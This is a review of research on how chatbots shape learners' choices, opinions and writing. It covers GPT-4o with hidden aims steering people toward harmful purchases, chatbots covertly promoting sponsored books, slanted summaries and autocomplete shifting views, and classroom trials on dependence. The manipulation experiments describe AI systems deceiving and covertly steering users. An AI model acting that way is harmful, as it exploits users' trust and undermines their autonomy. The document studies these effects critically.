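Advice on what to buy or do is closer to advice on what to study. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 adults imaginary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy on a budget or how to handle a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o and rated them again. One version of the chatbot was set up to help, another had a hidden aim of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of manipulative tactics from the psychological literature.

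| What people did after the conversation | Helpful version | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful purchase | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved towards the best purchase | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Moved to a harmful way of coping | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved towards the best way of coping | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these rates, so an operator who wanted to steer students would not need expertise in psychology. Between 76% and 87% of people in the manipulated groups still described the chatbot as helpful. The figures for harmful moves are somewhat inflated, because they include people who swapped one harmful option for another. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may defer to a chatbot more readily when a bad choice has no real consequences for them.

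In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the sponsored books afterwards. Anyone who had noticed no bias counts as zero.

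| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Placed them near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot actively recommended them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot recommended them while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

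Position alone had little effect, but actively recommending sponsored books nearly tripled the share of participants who chose one. The warning and label lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A tutor that recommends a sponsor's course could probably carry a similar label and keep most of its influence.

The harm to these readers was modest. The sponsored books had been picked at random, so they were presumably no worse than the rest. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in place of the book, similar shares of each group kept the book. After learning which books were sponsored, a net of about 5% of those the chatbot had tried to persuade switched from keeping the book to taking the money. The stakes would be higher if a chatbot steered a student towards an expensive degree, but the student would probably also spend longer on the decision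 and consult other people.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The topics were public policy, finance and health. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative techniques, and gave another a covert goal but told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards, which is a fairer baseline than no information, because a student without a chatbot might well read a one-sided page. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the effects differed significantly between countries and between topics, so results from one country may not hold in another.

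Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. An audit that counts such techniques in a chatbot's answers may therefore pass a system that sways people and fail one that doesn't. This is another reason to test influence on people, including people outside Britain and the United States, where researchers recruited participants for most of the other experiments.

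### Persuasion that corrects mistakes

Language models can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories, including that the moon landings were fake. The reduction was still present two months later. In the quiz, true advice from Claude raised accuracy by 12 points, more than advice from paid humans did.

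The quiz takers rejected Claude's false advice 54% of the time, although it argued fluently and they could not look anything up. True advice was proportionally more effective, removing two-fifths of the errors, while false advice spoiled about a fifth of the correct answers. Knowing something about a question evidently gives people some protection against a bad argument.

This suggests that persuasion by a chatbot does not always reduce a learner's autonomy. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after hearing good evidence has been influenced, but is now better able to judge the matter. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work by Costello and others (2026) in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. In Hackenburg and colleagues' own experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A persuasive model's effect on a student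 therefore depends largely on who sets its aim and whether anyone checks its facts.

### From adult volunteers to school students

The participants in these experiments were adults, recruited mostly through websites that pay people to take part in research. Their average age was 39 in the study of political bias and about 31 in the study of manipulated choices, which excluded people with physical or mental illnesses. The effects could be larger or smaller for a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot about homework.

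Younger students usually know less about a topic, which is often why they ask. In the 2026 experiments on opinion, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This compares persuaders and doesn't directly measure how easily each group changed its mind, but it suggests that knowledge matters. A school that provides a chatbot also lends it some authority, whereas the quiz takers were warned that their partner might be unhelpful.

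On the other hand, students hear from teachers, parents and classmates who may contradict the chatbot, and most of their questions don't lead it to argue determinedly for fifteen minutes. Many adults in these experiments had little reason to care about covenant marriage or an imaginary fitness tracker. A teenager with firm views on religion or a career may be harder to persuade than an adult with no view.

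The adult results make it likely that a model instructed to persuade could influence many students, since there is no obvious reason why only adults would be open to persuasion, but they don't show how large that influence would be. Measuring it would require misleading children on purpose, which an ethics committee should be slow to approve. Better evidence on younger students may therefore have to come from persuasion that uses accurate claims, or from lessons where a teacher corrects the false advice immediately afterwards.

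## Experiments in which ordinary help shifts opinion and style

Students usually want a chatbot to explain something or improve a draft, not to change their minds. Audits have found slants in this kind of output but did not measure their effect on people, and most of the persuasion experiments gave the model a side to promote. In another group of experiments, people read a summary or write with an assistant, and researchers check whether the model's slant has affected their opinions or prose. In some of these the slant is the model's own, and in others the researchers added it secretly, but the model always appears to be just informing or helping.

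### Two protests in four versions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 American adults read about two protests that most of them probably knew little about. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was the 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups that demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

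Each person read one of four versions, chosen at random. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it survey answers typical of that political outlook. All the summaries were factually accurate, but their framing differed. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

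| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, so the default summary's effect was very modest. But it was half the effect of the summary the researchers deliberately made liberal.

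The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives (−0.17), possibly because its instructions went against the model's own lean and produced less convincing text. The default version's effect was statistically significant across all readers but not within any of the three groups. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but further tests also found moderate evidence of no effect within each group, which is hard to reconcile with the overall result. The default version's effect matters most for ordinary use, but it is therefore less certain than the effect of the deliberately liberal version.

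The experiment uses Wikipedia as a comparison, not as a neutral standard. In a companion paper, *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) state that they do not think any source can be unbiased, and that they chose Wikipedia because people use it to look up history. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so the Wikipedia text may itself have moved people in either direction. "More liberal" therefore means only more liberal than Wikipedia's readers, and the experiment can't show which account was fairer. Karell points out in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that Wikipedia's editing is at least open to inspection, while the development of chatbots is not.

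The experiment covers two events and one model from 2024. Shu and colleagues also examined GPT-4o's summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, and usually found a liberal framing there too, even with simpler instructions. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries by older and mostly small models changed the sentiment of the source in about 22% of cases. Neither of these checks involved readers.

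Reading the default summaries is the closest case so far to a student getting help with history. Nobody meant to steer the readers, so most accounts of manipulation would not apply. Yet the slant in the summaries changed what people thought about strikes and curricula.

### More facts and a different opinion

People also learned more from GPT-4o's summaries. In their first experiment, Karell and colleagues gave 193 people either a GPT-4o summary of the Seattle strike or a blog post by experts at the University of Washington, then asked factual questions. Their second experiment compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia on both protests. That experiment had the same number of participants and the same four versions as Shu and colleagues' experiment, so the readers were probably the same people.

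In both experiments, readers of the default AI summaries remembered more than readers of the Wikipedia text, with an effect size of 0.48. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the AI text would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the Wikipedia text about 63% of the time. Telling people that an AI had written the summary made no significant difference. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also remembered more than Wikipedia readers.

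The first experiment favoured the model because the model's prompt included the test questions and their answers. The second was fairer because the researchers chose questions that a reader could answer from any of the four versions. Karell and colleagues suspect that readability explains the advantage, because GPT-4o's sentences tended to be shorter than Wikipedia's and scored as easier to read. They had too few texts to test this properly, and they measured only what people remembered immediately after reading.

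A text can improve readers' recall and also shift their opinions, because the two effects depend on different parts of it. The quiz covered facts that all the versions shared, while the slant lay in what else each version emphasised. Two accounts of the strike could both give the figure of 65,000 workers, but one might then discuss the shipyard workers' pay and the other the mayor's warnings of revolution. The two sets of readers could all remember the number correctly and still form different views of strikes. Clear writing may even help a summary convey its emphasis, just as it helps convey the facts.

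Schools often judge study aids by test scores. A school that compared these summaries with Wikipedia this way would choose GPT-4o, with good reason, but its test would not detect the change in opinion. In standard deviations, the gain in recall was more than three times as large as the default summary's effect on opinion. A student might reasonably accept that trade, but would have to know about it first.

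### One reader and a million readers

The default summary's effect of 0.10 points means very little for a single reader. Dividing 0.10 by the effect size of 0.14 gives a standard deviation of about 0.71, so people who read the same text differed from one another far more than the two groups' averages did. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two texts had the same effect. A teacher therefore couldn't tell from one student's opinion which text the student had read.

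The same shift is more visible in a large population. A score above 3.5 is closer to "somewhat liberal" than to "moderate". With a standard deviation of 0.71, about 48% of Wikipedia's readers would score above 3.5, compared with about 54% of the default summary's readers. Among a million people, that is a difference of roughly 56,000. It is so large partly because 3.5 is close to the average score, so a small shift moves many people above it. For scores above 4.5, the difference would be about 22,000.

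These figures assume that everyone would otherwise have read Wikipedia and that the effect lasts, which the experiment did not test. They also assume that everyone reads text with the same lean, which is more likely with one popular model than with many different textbooks.

The larger number may not make the loss of autonomy any worse, because autonomy belongs to individuals and each of those million readers has had only a slight push. The number is a better reason to worry about how much influence a few developers have over public opinion.

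### Indian and American writers

An assistant can also influence what students write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, while the others saw grey suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could press a key to accept them.

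The first food the model suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although the researchers hadn't asked for Western suggestions. Its suggestions became more Indian once a writer had typed something that hinted at an Indian answer.

| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
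| Average time with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |

Indian and American writers both saved a lot of time, and the difference between their savings could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues' claim that Americans benefited more is true only of the gain per accepted suggestion. Indian writers accepted more suggestions and had to change them more often.

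To compare the texts, the researchers converted each into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and style, then measured the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them.

This measure can't show which group moved, so the researchers also compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who did not. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved toward that of unaided Americans (effect size 0.22) more than Americans' writing moved toward that of unaided Indians (0.12). A larger shift among Indian writers is plausible given what the model suggested, but the evidence for it is not strong. Indian writers took more of their text from the model, which could explain part of the difference. The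 statistical tests also treated thousands of pairs as independent, although they came from only 118 people, so the results look more certain than they are.

A second test avoids the problem with pairs. The researchers trained a simple program to predict a writer's country from the text. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided writing and 83.5% for writing with suggestions. For the emails, which don't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, only slightly above the about 55% it would have reached by always choosing the larger group. Grammar corrections don't seem to explain the drop, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

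The essays show the kind of detail that could be lost when people write with suggestions. An Indian participant who wrote unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, new clothes, gifts and "happiness and warmth", much of which could also describe Christmas. An unaided essay on biryani mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one written with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". Neither assisted essay misrepresents its subject, but an outsider would learn less from them than from the unaided ones.

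The evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote about is weak. Sushi was the favourite food in three assisted Indian essays and in none of the unaided ones. Indian public figures appeared in 44% of assisted essays, compared with 54% of unaided ones. Both differences involve just a few people. The participants were paid crowdworkers with an incentive to finish quickly, and a student who cares about an essay might reject more suggestions.

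Agarwal and colleagues measured writing, not belief, so a participant who accepted a bland sentence about Diwali may think of the festival as before. The effect on writing still matters for students, because choosing which details of their own lives to include is part of learning to write, and the assistant made some of those choices before the participants could.

### Assistants with an opinion

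An earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), measured both writing and belief. In it, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for one side, and they were repeated in its input as the person typed so that it would not simply follow the writer's own view.

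People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the view it promoted as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount (effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.19).

Laziness explains only part of this. People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side. They leaned that way from the first sentence, so the assistant's arguments do not seem to have persuaded them gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have just written. A student who accepts a suggested sentence in favour of school uniforms might then feel that they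 support uniforms.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said so, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

In a 2026 follow-up, several of the same researchers repeated the test with more contentious questions about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes and standardised tests in education. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. This shift is several times larger than the one from Shu and colleagues' default summaries, which might be expected because the researchers had told the assistant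 to take a side.

The opinions of people who accepted no suggestions also shifted. This counts against the idea that people infer their opinions from the text they accept, although reading a suggestion may still have changed what they wrote next. Reading the arguments doesn't fully explain the effect either. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that suggestions shown during writing shifted opinions more than the same arguments in a fixed list. Suggestions may have more influence while people are still deciding what to say.

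People's opinions still shifted when the researchers warned them about the assistant's bias, whether before or after they wrote. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, explains this in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Warning banners similarly did little to weaken the influence of sycophantic chatbots. A general warning may fail because the writer still doesn't know which sentence to distrust or what argument is missing. Naaman told Science News about writing down some thoughts before asking an AI for help. This habit sounds sensible, but the experiments did not test it.

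### Editing everyone's posts

Students also read their classmates' writing, which a model may have edited. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve social media posts or turn short arguments into posts while preserving the writer's meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and school uniforms. On most topics, the edited posts still leaned consistently in one direction. One model, Google's Gemma 3, made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism.

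The models' stated opinions did not reliably predict how they edited. Their answers about atheism were positive when they were asked directly, but their edits tended to make other people's posts about it more negative. A survey of a model's values could therefore fail to show how it would change a student's draft, or even suggest the opposite.

To estimate the effect on a whole group, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread. Each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At every step, people combine the opinion they started with and the opinions they read from others:

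new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion read

Here λ is stubbornness. The AI edits each post before others read it, keeping a share *m* of the writer's opinion and replacing the rest with a fixed opinion of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and people influence one another evenly, the group's average eventually moves by the size of a single round of edits multiplied by:

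(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a class starts at 0.40 on school uniforms, the AI's own position is 0.70 and *m* is 0.9. One round of edits raises the average post by 0.03. If λ is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9, and the class settles near 0.49, because students adjust to the edited posts and then write new ones that are edited as well. If students hold their views more firmly and λ is 0.6, the multiplier is only about 0.6. The class then moves by less than 0.03, so the group dampens the slant instead of amplifying it.

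In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter accounts, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the size of the initial bias, depending on the settings. The connections between accounts were real, but the opinions and stubbornness were simulated, and nobody measured whether real people changed their minds. The result therefore shows only how a small bias could grow.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. Grok backed up posts opposing abortion more often than posts supporting it. The researchers traced this mainly to one guideline in the feature's published instructions, which called for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, they found no statistically significant lean.

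### Whether small shifts add up

Small effects could accumulate in students who use these tools week after week, but this is mostly an inference. Karell says in the Yale University announcement that the effects of AI summaries "could compound" for frequent users, but the experiment involved one sitting. Jakesch and colleagues also tested a single use. They argue that regular use could have larger effects, but call the shift they produced "likely transient".

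There is better evidence on fading than on accumulation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month, and much less after five to ten months. Repetition and fading work against each other, and simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the balance. Suppose that each summary moves a reader by 0.10 points, as in Shu and colleagues' experiment, and that 40% of any shift survives each month. With one summary a month, the total levels off at:

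0.10 / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17 points

With one summary a week, the shift would level off at about 0.49 points. With one a day, it would reach 3.1 points, which is impossible for a typical reader, who starts at about 3.5 on a scale that ends at 5. Later summaries must therefore add less than the first. Students also don't read about strikes every day, and summaries of other topics may lean differently. The rate of fading used in the calculation comes from conversations in which a model was trying to persuade. The calculation can't predict the size of a lasting shift, but it shows that fading alone would not make frequent use harmless.

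*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* directly measured the effect of repeated exposure, though to a biased algorithm rather than a chatbot. People judged whether groups of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the algorithm's answer. Over 300 rounds, they changed their answer about a third of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Their own judgements became more biased after they had worked with it. The experiment supports the idea that people can absorb a bias through repetition, but making 300 quick judgements of faces is very different from writing history essays over a school year, when teachers and classmates also offer their views.

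## Classroom trials, interviews and records of real use

A student who studies with a chatbot eventually has to manage without it, in an exam or in an argument with a friend. Trials that remove the chatbot before the final test are therefore the best way to find out whether using it has made students better at judging things for themselves. Few of these trials deal with contested subjects, and much of the evidence comes from mathematics and practical advice.

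### Mathematics with and without safeguards

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

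Compared with students without AI, students using GPT Base earned 48% higher practice grades, and those using GPT Tutor earned 127% higher grades. When the researchers took the chatbots away, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than students who had never had one. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss but gave students no clear advantage once the chatbot was gone.

These percentages are relative to the scores of students without AI. If those students scored 30 out of 100 both in practice and on the later test (an invented figure), the GPT Base group would score about 44 in practice and 25 on the test. The GPT Tutor group would score about 68 in practice and about 30 on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would think both chatbots had taught students a lot.

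School mathematics has little cultural slant, so this trial is about dependence rather than perspective. Dependence still matters for epistemic autonomy, because a student who can't solve an equation alone will also struggle to check a chatbot's solution. A student who has never summarised a historical source alone may likewise struggle to check a chatbot's summary.

Other evidence supports this. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of classroom studies, concludes that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when lessons don't structure their use. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that learning requires.

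*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now old, so this is weak evidence about whether today's models teach better than GPT-4.

### One summary or several links

Chatbots spare readers the work of finding and combining sources. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people that tested whether this affects what they learn. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In one, 1,104 online participants imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They researched the topic with either Google or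 ChatGPT, then wrote advice for the friend.

The ChatGPT users spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and felt less ownership of the advice they wrote. Their texts were also shorter and more alike. Because a search engine may turn up more facts, another experiment gave 1,979 people fixed results, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The gap remained even when the core facts were the same. It also remained when everyone used Google and only some saw its AI-generated overview.

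infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people who did not know how the writers had done their research rated advice based on AI summaries as less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web searches. Adding links to the summaries did not solve the problem. Only about one participant in four clicked on any of them, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

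These results seem to conflict with Karell and colleagues' finding that people remembered more from GPT-4o's history summaries than from Wikipedia. But Wikipedia articles are also ready-made summaries, so neither group in that experiment had to find and combine sources. Karell and colleagues also tested recall of particular facts, while Melumad and Yun studied what people could produce after reading. Clear summaries may therefore help people answer factual questions but leave them less prepared to write an essay.

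Depth of knowledge is harder to measure than performance in mathematics. Melumad and Yun relied partly on people's own reports of how much they had learned, and someone who writes brief advice about tomatoes may know as much as someone who writes a page. Participants were also paid the same whatever the quality of their advice, so a student with a grade at stake might put more work into a summary. The similarity of the texts is probably the most important finding for autonomy. If students start from the same kind of summary and seldom look at the sources behind it, they have less to disagree about when they compare notes.

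### Deciding what to do about climate change

A chatbot can also make students do more of the work themselves. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) studied 270 students (average age 14.6) as they decided how a community should respond to climate change. The question had no single right answer, so it is closer than algebra to the subjects where slant matters.

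One group investigated the problem with an AI assistant that asked questions, asked for evidence and raised the views of people the student had overlooked, but would not make the decision. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help. The third had ordinary teacher-led lessons. Every student filled in a worksheet alone before and after. Markers scored each of seven steps from 1 to 4, giving a total between 7 and 28. The steps included identifying who is affected, comparing options and planning how to monitor the results.

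| Group | Score before | Score after | Average gain | Step ratings that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation with AI | 12.3 | 18.3 | 5.99 | 68% |
| Investigation without AI | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.63 | 55% |
| Teacher-led lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.59 | 33% |

The AI group gained 3.40 points more than the group with teacher-led lessons. The investigation alone accounts for 2.04 of those points (60%), and the AI for the other 1.36. Most studies of AI tutors have no group that investigates without AI, so the whole difference would have looked like an effect of the AI.

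Students who more often checked the assistant's claims against the lesson's sources also improved more (a correlation of 0.52). The checking may have helped them learn, but keener students probably both check more and learn more. The students had also had a short lesson on why a fluent answer can be wrong, which is easier to remember in a supervised classroom.

The AI's share of the gain is less certain than it looks, because Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the groups, and students in a class share a teacher. The usual correction divides the number of students by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between classes. Suppose, using invented figures, that each group had four classes of about 22 and that ρ was 0.15. The 90 students in a group would then provide only as much information as about 22 independent students. The t-statistic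 measures how clearly a difference stands out from chance. For the AI's advantage over the same investigation without AI, it would fall from 4.61 to about 2.3, just below the 2.4 or so needed for statistical significance with only eight classes. The advantage of both investigations over ordinary lessons would still be clearly significant after the same correction.

It is also odd that none of the 1,890 ratings dropped from the first worksheet to the second. Students have bad days and markers are inconsistent, so some ratings should have dropped even if every student learned something. The markers may have known which worksheets came second. Gousopoulos also does not name the AI model or report any later test of whether the gains lasted.

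### What trials count as autonomy

The philosopher of education Gert Biesta argues that education has three aims. Qualification gives people knowledge and skills, socialisation brings them into a community with its norms and values, and subjectification helps them take up their own positions and answer for them. Subjectification is the closest of these to learner autonomy.

*A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the results of 133 studies by these aims. Each study compared students who used an LLM with a group that did not. The effect size is again the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

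| Aim | What the studies measured | Number of effects | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Test scores, skills, critical thinking | 123 | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.87) |
| Socialisation | Willingness to communicate, joining in group work | 11 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.06) |
| Subjectification | Confidence, motivation, enjoyment, study strategies | 54 | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |

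Two-thirds of the effects concern knowledge and skills, and only 6% concern socialisation. Biesta's idea of socialisation includes passing on a culture's values, which a slanted model could affect. But the studies in this category measured how much students communicated and took part, not whose values they picked up.

The result for autonomy has a similar weakness. Huang, Wang and colleagues counted self-confidence, motivation, interest and enjoyment as signs of subjectification. These fit the psychologists' idea of felt autonomy, which can be high even when a chatbot's advice is one-sided. The positive effect of 0.65 therefore suggests that students feel more capable and motivated when they study with LLMs, but it provides little evidence of whether they can recognise a slant or name an option that the model left out.

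Huang, Wang and colleagues call the gains in autonomy smaller and more fragile than those in knowledge. The difference in size is only about 0.10, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that it could easily be chance. The evidence for fragility is stronger, since studies with up to 50 participants found an average effect of 1.04 on subjectification, while those with more than 100 found 0.47. Huang, Wang and colleagues take this to mean that autonomy grows best in small programmes. Another explanation is that small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, which would leave the average too high.

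The search for studies ended in March 2025, so all the models are old by now, and 87% of the studies used ChatGPT. Four-fifths of the studies took place in higher education and 78% in Asia, while only two came from Africa. The analysis does not separate tests that students took with the chatbot from tests they took without it, and the Turkish trial shows how much that can matter. *The calculator analogy* compares this meta-analysis with three others from 2025. All four found positive effects on average, but LLMs are too recent for studies of their long-term effects on learning.

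### Students on checking and dependence

Interviews can reveal habits that don't show up in test scores. For *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed university students in China in July and August 2026, analysed 313 responses, and interviewed 18 of the students for about an hour each.

Of those surveyed, 89% said they had become more efficient with AI, but only 74% said they had become better at judging whether its output was accurate. More thought their growing skill with AI had improved their assignment grades (75%) than their exam grades (61%). Students seldom have AI in an exam, so this gap fits the Turkish trial, although nobody checked the grades in the survey.

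Almost all of them (92%) said that they verify what AI tells them, but students in the interviews meant different things by verifying. One asked for a link to each paper and then checked that the paper existed. Another compared answers from different AI tools and took agreement as a good sign. Comparing tools may catch a random mistake, but it won't catch a slant that the tools share, and models from different companies do share some slants. A third student had accepted a wrong answer about tax law, and concluded that people need to know a field before they can judge AI's answers about it.

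How much students delegated to AI depended more on their circumstances than on their personality. Some thought a problem through before asking for help, or asked for guided steps. Two said that deadlines made them think less for themselves or rely on AI more. One admitted to skipping the intermediate reasoning, which left "less of my own logical thinking". Another said they had learned a lot by asking questions step by step but had also become lazier. One student noticed that someone who follows an AI-generated plan may never consider the problem as a whole.

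AI also made it easier for one student to ask for help, because it removed the embarrassment of approaching a teacher. Relying on a chatbot could increase the autonomy of someone who would otherwise have stayed silent.

Fan and Liu's sample was not random, and students may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Interviews also miss any slant the students did not notice.

### When the alternative is a paywall

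Most of these studies compare a chatbot with decent teaching or a working search engine, but many students have neither. Olaniyan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten university students, five from the Global North and five from the Global South, for *Generative artificial intelligence and epistemic (in)justice*. Those in the South often relied on AI because their universities and infrastructure left them little alternative, and they used it to reach research behind paywalls. Those in the North found it convenient but could do without it, and were more critical of its limits.

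For a student who can't afford a journal article, a slanted summary of it may be much better than nothing. The student learns that the research exists, which terms to search for and perhaps that experts disagree. On Raz's account of autonomy, this can add real options despite the slant. Telling such a student to avoid chatbots because they lean towards Western values would, in removing that one influence, also cut off access to many others.

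In the same interviews, students who used AI out of necessity, and so had less choice about using it, also worried about its reliability and about how well its answers fitted their own context. A student who can't open the original article can't check an AI summary against it, so the students who gain most from the access AI gives them may be the least able to check its answers. Ten interviews can show that these problems occur, but they are too few to show how common they are.

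The evidence that access can improve learning is stronger. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, report a randomised trial in Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country. For six weeks, first-year senior secondary students practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, under a teacher's guidance. In English, they ended up 0.23 standard deviations ahead of students outside the programme. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, they were 0.31 standard deviations ahead.

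If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.23 means a randomly chosen participant would outscore a randomly chosen non-participant in English about 56% of the time. That is a useful gain for six weeks. Girls gained more than boys, which is encouraging because fewer girls than boys are online in the region. Students who started with better results also gained more, so the programme could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

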